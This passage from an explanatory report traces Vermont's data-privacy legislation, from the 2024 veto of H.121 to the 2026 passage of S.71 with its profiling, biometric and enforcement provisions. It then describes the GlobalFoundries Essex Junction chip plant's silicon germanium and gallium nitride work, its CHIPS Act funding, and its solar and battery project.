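Advertisers asked Governor Scott to veto the bill. According to the American Advertising Federation's letter, *Veto Request* (2024), the bill's limits on data collection would have made useful products worse for Vermonters and harmed local businesses. Scott vetoed it on June 13. In his veto letter, Scott (2024) acknowledged that the private right to sue was narrow but thought it would make Vermont a "national outlier", hurt mid-sized employers and frighten small ones. He objected to the bill's design rules for children's online services because courts had already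 blocked a similar law in California and Vermont might have to pay for a similar court fight. He also thought the bill's complexity and unusual definitions would put Vermont businesses at a disadvantage. He proposed that Vermont adopt Connecticut's law, as New Hampshire largely had.

Clark answered each point. She called the outlier claim "simply false" because Vermonters had been able to sue under the Consumer Protection Act since 1967. This was true of consumer law in general, but Scott was comparing privacy laws, few of which let individuals sue. Her answer on small businesses was stronger. The bill did not apply to companies with data on fewer than 25,000 consumers, and she suspected that Scott was reacting to an earlier draft. She added that businesses had asked for some of the departures from Connecticut's law, including more flexible data limits. On the children's rules, she said the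 drafters had learned from the California ruling, the rules would not start until July 2025, and her office could defend them without extra money.

On June 17 the House voted 128 to 17 to override the veto, well above the 97 votes needed. The Senate had passed the bill five weeks earlier, but its override vote failed 14 to 15, as LegiScan's *VT H0121* (2024) page records. That was six votes short of the required two-thirds.

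### Narrower laws

After that defeat, legislators had more success with laws on single subjects. In 2025 they passed a new version of the children's part of H.121 as the Vermont Age-Appropriate Design Code Act. Act 75 (S.23) deals with election deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made images, audio or video of things that never happened.

Act 101 (H.814), which also extended the AI Advisory Council, covers neurological rights and the use of AI in health and human services. Act 156 (H.816) concerns AI in therapy. H.211 expands the state's oversight of data brokers, which was previously based on the 2018 law at issue in the first Clearview suit. None of these laws imposes the kind of general duties on AI developers that Priestley had proposed.

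### How S.71 differs from H.121

The Senate backed a version of S.71, a broad privacy bill, by 29 to 0 in March 2025. The House passed the bill with 129 votes in favor on May 26, 2026, and Scott signed it as Act 145 on June 16. It takes effect on January 1, 2028. The official text, Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to consumer data privacy and online surveillance* (2026), carries the date of his signature. One compliance website, in Recording Law's *Vermont Passes Data Privacy and Online Surveillance Act (S.71)* (2026), wrongly reports that he vetoed the bill on June 8.

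| | H.121, vetoed in 2024 | S.71, in force from 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Those with data on at least 25,000 consumers | Those with data on at least 35,000 consumers, or sensitive data on 3,000, or that offer data on 3,000 for sale |
| Data they may collect | What the requested product or service needs | What is reasonably necessary for the purposes they disclose |
| Sale of sensitive data | Banned | Allowed with consent |
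| Suits by individuals | Allowed in limited cases | Not allowed |
| Rules for children's services | Included | In the separate 2025 law |

S.71 is looser on most points, but its lower thresholds cover some fairly small companies. The bill would apply to a gym chain that uses fingerprints to admit 3,000 Vermonters, fewer than one resident in 200. Purchases do not count toward the thresholds if a company uses the data only to complete a payment.

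Scott had asked for Connecticut's law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Perseverance Pays Off for Vermont Privacy Efforts* describes S.71 as closely resembling the 2025 version of that law and as among the broadest in the country. Connecticut had strengthened its law in the meantime, as Clark had predicted in 2024, so Vermont ended up with a stronger law than if it had copied the original.

#### Profiling

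The part of S.71 closest to Priestley's bills concerns profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate people or predict things about them. Vermonters can opt out of profiling used in automated decisions about lending, housing, insurance, education, criminal justice, employment or health care. After such a decision about them, they can, where feasible, question the result, learn the reason and see the data behind it. For housing, they can also have wrong data corrected and the decision reconsidered.

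Exemptions remove much of this protection. S.71 exempts chartered banks and credit unions, data covered by the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act on financial privacy, and credit reporting that complies with federal law. The lender in the earlier example would owe its applicants little or nothing under S.71. The law also exempts insurers, securities firms, most health care providers and data about job applicants. Landlords are generally not exempt, except when they use tenant-screening reports in line with federal credit reporting rules.

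Companies that profile people for these decisions must write an impact assessment that covers the purpose, the data used, the known limits of the system and the monitoring after launch. The attorney general can demand the assessment during an investigation, but it is confidential and exempt from public records requests. H.340 would have put audits in a public online database.

S.71 also requires companies to state in their privacy notices whether they collect, use or sell personal data to train large language models. It gives people no specific right to refuse this use. A company needs consent to use old data for an incompatible new purpose, except for internal research to develop or improve products. AI developers will probably argue that training falls under that exception, and the law puts the burden of proof on them.

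#### Biometric and public data

S.71 counts measurements taken from a photograph as biometric data if a company makes them to identify a specific person, but it does not count the photograph itself. Companies need consent to process biometric data and may use it only as far as reasonably necessary for the purpose. S.71 does not protect information that is already public, but it does not treat as public any biometric data that a business collected without the person's knowledge, or the profiles that people-search websites compile from scattered sources.

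These definitions describe Clearview's product almost exactly. The company could no longer argue that it is free to use its face measurements because the photographs were on public websites. But S.71 applies only to companies that do business in Vermont or aim products or services at its residents, and it does not remove the jurisdiction problem that ended the last suit.

### Enforcement by the attorney general alone

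Business groups had reason to be fairly satisfied with the 2026 laws. *Data Privacy, Technology and AI*, a review of the session by the Vermont law firm DRM, describes the laws as a compromise between privacy advocates and businesses that feared Vermont would become an outlier. The firm thinks they are broadly in line with those of neighboring states. The Vermont General Assembly's *S.71 (Act 145)* (2026) lists the Vermont Chamber of Commerce and the Vermont Bankers' Association among the witnesses.

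The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy advocacy group, and Consumer Reports had urged legislators to vote no in the hope of a stronger bill. EPIC complained in *Vermont Governor Signs Data Privacy Bill* (2026) that the law largely follows those of other states, which it thinks fail to protect consumers. Its advice was risky because Vermont had held out for a stronger bill in 2024 and ended up with no general privacy law for two more years.

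How much Vermonters lost by not getting the private right of action in H.121 is debatable. They would have had to prove actual damages, and a person whose face ends up in a database has often lost no money. Private plaintiffs would also have faced the same limits on jurisdiction as the State did against Clearview. The right would have been more useful against large companies with many customers in Vermont, particularly after a leak or misuse of sensitive data that caused measurable losses. Clark's main argument was that without private suits, taxpayers must pay for all enforcement.

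Legislators accepted that argument to some extent. They wrote into S.71 that they had decided not to let consumers sue, that they intended to give the attorney general's office more money in return, and that the office might need a data privacy unit. If the office does not get the money, the legislature "may consider" adding a private right of action. This statement of intent provides no funds, and a later legislature can ignore it. The attorney general must report every December on how many violation notices the office has sent and how many cases it has brought, which will give legislators some figures to use.

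Until June 30, 2029, the attorney general must also give a company 60 days to fix any fixable violation before suing. From July 2029, the office can sue immediately.

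## The GlobalFoundries chip plant in Essex Junction

The 2018 task force considered regulation and also called for incentives to develop an AI industry in Vermont. The state already had a large chip plant, which now supplies AI data centers but does not make the processors that run AI models. IBM opened the plant in Essex Junction, a small city near Burlington, in 1957 and handed it over to GlobalFoundries in 2015. The company and federal agencies usually call it the Burlington plant in their documents.

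GlobalFoundries, based in Malta, New York, is a foundry, meaning it makes chips to other companies' designs. It is one of only four companies outside China that make current and older types of chips for others on its scale, and the only American one, according to NIST's *GlobalFoundries (Vermont)*. Being the only American company in that group explains much of the federal government's interest in its Vermont plant, which is almost 70 years old. NIST, the federal standards institute, houses the office that subsidizes chip factories.

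### Chips for AI data centers

Chip plants work on thin discs called wafers, and each wafer yields many chips. The Essex Junction plant uses wafers 200 mm across. Makers of the most advanced processors use 300 mm wafers, which have 2.25 times the area, and newer machines that can draw much finer features. The processors that train and run large AI models need those fine features because each contains tens of billions of transistors. The Vermont plant cannot make such processors, and its federal subsidy is meant for new 200 mm technologies.

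The plant makes chips for jobs such as handling radio signals and moving data quickly, where the material and design of each transistor can matter more than how many there are. Its main contribution to AI is in silicon germanium. Adding germanium to part of a silicon transistor lets current cross it faster, so the transistor can amplify signals that change many billions of times a second.

AI data centers need such signals because a large model runs on many processors that constantly exchange results. Copper wires lose too much of a fast signal over more than a few meters, so longer connections use optical fiber, with a transceiver at each end to convert between electricity and light. *GlobalFoundries Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* (Johansen, 2026) lists two uses for silicon germanium in transceivers: a driver chip that strengthens the outgoing electrical signal that controls the light, and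 an amplifier that boosts the faint current that incoming light produces in a detector. GlobalFoundries' current technology handles 200 gigabits per second on each channel, so a transceiver with eight channels could carry 1.6 terabits per second.

In September 2026 Marvell, which designs chips for data centers, expanded a multi-year agreement with GlobalFoundries to increase silicon germanium capacity in Vermont, as Reuters reported in *GlobalFoundries, Marvell expand chip capacity deal for AI data center connectivity*, carried by KSL. In their announcement, *GlobalFoundries and Marvell expand collaboration for next-generation optical connectivity*, carried by Design & Reuse, the companies promise "significant capacity" but don't give the number of wafers or the price.

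The deal responds to growing demand. GlobalFoundries' sales for communications infrastructure and data centers grew 81% in a year and made up about 17% of its $1.899 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026. These figures cover all of the company's plants, not only the one in Vermont. The growth ties the Vermont plant more closely to spending on AI data centers, which could fall. Customers are paying in advance for some of the new silicon germanium capacity, which shifts part of that risk onto them.

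### Why data centers want gallium nitride

The plant's other AI-related product, gallium nitride, is at a much earlier stage. Chips made with this material switch high voltages with little loss and are useful in power supplies.

A modern power supply changes one voltage into another by switching a current on and off rapidly and smoothing the result. The transistor that does the switching wastes energy in two ways. While it is on, its resistance causes a loss, in watts, equal to the current squared times the resistance. It also loses some energy at every switch, because it briefly carries current while the voltage across it is high, and this loss grows with the number of switches per second.

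Gallium nitride can withstand a much stronger electric field than silicon before breaking down. A gallium nitride transistor can therefore block the same voltage with a shorter path for the current, which lowers its resistance. It also needs less electric charge to turn on and off, so it switches faster and loses less energy each time. Faster switching allows smaller coils and capacitors, since they only have to store energy briefly between switches.

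These advantages matter more as data centers move to distributing power at 800 volts. Power is voltage times current, so a rack of servers that uses 120 kilowatts needs 2,500 amps at 48 volts but only 150 amps at 800 volts. With the same copper, the heat lost in the wiring would fall by a factor of nearly 280. But processors run at around one volt, so converters have to lower the voltage right next to them, where there is little room and heat is hard to remove.

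Navitas Semiconductor, a California company that designs gallium nitride chips, showed one solution at an Nvidia showcase in June 2026. According to Compound Semiconductor's *Navitas shows DC-DC board at NIVDIA event*, its circuit board converts 800 volts to 6 volts without the usual intermediate stage at 48 volts. The board has 16 gallium nitride transistors, switches a million times a second and is meant to reach a peak efficiency of 97.5%. With two 97.5% stages in a row, only about 95% of the power would get through, and the 120-kilowatt rack would lose almost 6 kilowatts instead of 3. The 97.5% is Navitas's own target and applies only at the best operating point, so the savings in daily use would probably be smaller.

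### Samples, but no volume production yet

GlobalFoundries makes its gallium nitride chips by growing a thin layer of the material on ordinary silicon wafers. This lets the plant use much of its existing equipment, and silicon wafers are far cheaper than wafers of solid gallium nitride. But the atoms in the two crystals are spaced differently, and the crystals shrink by different amounts as they cool, which can crack the layer or bend the whole wafer. Engineers have to grow other layers in between to absorb the strain.

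The company has bought or licensed a good deal of the technology:

- In July 2024 it acquired a portfolio of gallium nitride power designs from Tagore Technology, as GlobalFoundries (2024) announced.
- It then made a licensing and development agreement with Finwave Semiconductor to bring that company's technology to volume production in Vermont, according to company text on TechPowerUp, a hardware news site.
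- In November 2025 it licensed designs for 650-volt and 80-volt transistors from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced processors. GlobalFoundries (2025) expected products in late 2026.
- Later that month it agreed to develop and make Navitas's next generation of chips in Vermont, for AI data centers among other uses, as reported in Evertiq's *GF partners with Navitas to strengthen GaN ecosystem in US* (2025).

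Development of the TSMC designs was due to start at the plant in early 2026, with production later that year, according to I-Connect007, an electronics trade publication. In September 2026, Compound Semiconductor's *Navitas announces US-made Gen 5 GaNFast chips* reported that the first Navitas wafers would ship that month. Navitas would have samples for its own use in October and for selected customers before the end of the year.

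So even if everything went to plan, Navitas's Vermont-made chips would still be samples at the end of 2026. Volume production had probably not begun, because customers normally test such parts for some time before they order large numbers. The first Vermont-made family is due to include a 650-volt transistor with a resistance of 11 milliohms, the same ratings as the transistors on the board that Navitas showed in June. The board's transistors presumably came from another plant, since the Vermont shipments started three months later.

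GlobalFoundries has been saying for some time that volume production is close. When it won federal money for the program in October 2023, it wrote that the award brought it closer to large-scale production (GlobalFoundries, 2023). It used almost the same words about another award in December 2024. This may only reflect how long it takes to bring a new material into a factory, but the company's promised dates deserve some caution.

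Gallium nitride is also unlikely to support the plant by itself soon. Navitas had total revenue of $14 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to Semiconductor Today's *Navitas’s revenue grows 33% in Q3, driven by high-power markets*. That is less than 1% of GlobalFoundries' revenue in the same quarter, and only some of it would go to Navitas's chip manufacturer. Navitas is growing, though, and GlobalFoundries hopes to sell gallium nitride chips to other customers, including carmakers.

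### The CHIPS Act award

The federal CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 subsidizes chip factories in the United States. On November 20, 2024, the Commerce Department finalized an award to GlobalFoundries of up to $1.587 billion, with $1.575 billion for construction and equipment and $12 million for training workers. GlobalFoundries planned to invest about $14 billion of its own and others' money in New York and Vermont over more than ten years.

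Vermont's part was up to $125 million, or about 8% of the construction and equipment money. The money was meant to modernize the Essex Junction plant and make it the first in the country able to produce the newest kind of gallium nitride chips on silicon in high volume. The project also covers silicon germanium. NIST expected the project to create 1,000 construction jobs. For manufacturing, NIST gives only a combined figure of 1,100 new jobs in the two states, so Vermont's expected share of the permanent jobs is unclear.

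The $125 million is a maximum, which the department pays out as the company reaches milestones in construction, production and sales. GlobalFoundries had not disclosed those milestones when the award became final (Manufacturing Dive, 2024), so Vermonters cannot easily tell how much of the money the plant has earned.

In October 2026, the department and the company agreed to redirect up to $955 million of the existing award toward modernizing and expanding the plants in Malta and Essex Junction, without increasing the total award, as reported in Semiconductor Today's *GlobalFoundries’ CHIPS Program award amended to support $5bn investment in Malta, NY*. In return, GlobalFoundries agreed to raise its investment in these plants to $5 billion. The announcement does not divide the $955 million between the two states, so Vermont's share may now exceed $125 million, but nobody has published a new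 figure.

The priorities also seem to have shifted. The original Vermont project focused mainly on gallium nitride. The announcement of the amendment instead lists silicon germanium, which the Vermont plant makes, and two technologies for connecting chips: silicon photonics, which puts optical components on a chip, and silicon interposers, which link several chips inside one package. The interposers are to come from Malta. Gallium nitride may still get its earlier funding, but the new funding responds to demand for faster connections in AI data centers.

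The amendment came in the same month as a much larger plan for New York. Japan is to finance two new factories at the Malta site with up to $21 billion under a trade agreement with the United States, according to Evertiq's *GlobalFoundries to operate two Japan-funded fabs in New York* (2026). The original CHIPS award had included a new factory there, so the Japanese money may have freed part of the award for other uses. In 2024 GlobalFoundries also confirmed more than $550 million in funding from New York State, over four times the federal ceiling for Vermont. A state as small as Vermont can hardly match that, so it is not surprising that the company builds its new factories in Malta and upgrades the old one in Essex Junction.

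In a separate agreement, the federal government will take a stake of about 4% in GlobalFoundries. The company expects this to bring total federal ownership to about 7% once all related agreements are final. The government would then be a part-owner of the Vermont plant as well as one of its main sources of subsidy.

### Defense money and the tech hub

The federal government had funded gallium nitride chip development in Vermont before the CHIPS award. GlobalFoundries won $30 million to buy tools and develop production on 200 mm wafers, according to Evertiq's *GF secures $30M federal funding to develop next-gen GaN Chips*. The October 2023 award added $35 million. In December 2024 the Defense Department's Trusted Access Program Office, which secures chip supplies for the military, awarded another $9.5 million, according to WAMC's *GlobalFoundries receives grant to advance GaN chip production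 in Essex Junction* (2024). That award was for more tools, prototyping and reliability tests, according to Semiconductor Digest.

The three awards total $74.5 million, about 60% of the original CHIPS ceiling for Vermont. The military is interested in gallium nitride mainly for uses other than data centers. The material is also good at producing strong radio signals, and GlobalFoundries listed aerospace and defense first among the intended uses in 2023. Companies that want it for AI power supplies will benefit from work that the government partly funded for other reasons.

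The regional "tech hub" was supposed to build an industry around the plant. The V GaN Tech Hub (2024), whose partners include GlobalFoundries and the University of Vermont, set out its plan in a document for the federal Economic Development Administration. New and existing companies would design gallium nitride chips, with help from suppliers of design software, and the partners would train workers. They wanted the United States to lead the world in high-power and high-frequency chips within ten years, and they counted on state and local government support. The idea makes sense for Vermont because a foundry earns money only from making chips, while much of the industry's value goes to the companies that design them. But a design industry needs experienced engineers, who would have to choose Burlington over much larger technology centers.

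### Solar panels and Vermont's largest battery

A chip plant uses electricity day and night, and even a brief dip in voltage can disrupt its machines and ruin the wafers inside. In October 2026 GlobalFoundries and its partners marked the completion of about 6 megawatts of solar panels and a 16-megawatt battery in Essex Junction. The panels stand on more than 30 acres of former industrial land. Governor Scott attended the ceremony. The systems would not be fully online until some months later.

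The solar panels will cover only part of the plant's electricity needs. In Vermont's climate, 6 megawatts of panels might average a little under 1 megawatt over a year. The battery is probably more valuable. It can charge when demand is low and discharge during the few hours when demand on the regional grid is highest, which lowers the charges based on those peaks. Michael Herbert, a co-founder of Lightshift Energy, which helped develop the project, called it Vermont's largest battery and said it would also save other Vermonters money by delaying expensive power line upgrades. The savings depend heavily on how many hours the battery can run at full power, which GlobalFoundries did not disclose. Dan Colello, who manages the plant, said his team had studied the design thoroughly to make sure the battery would not disturb the plant's sensitive equipment.
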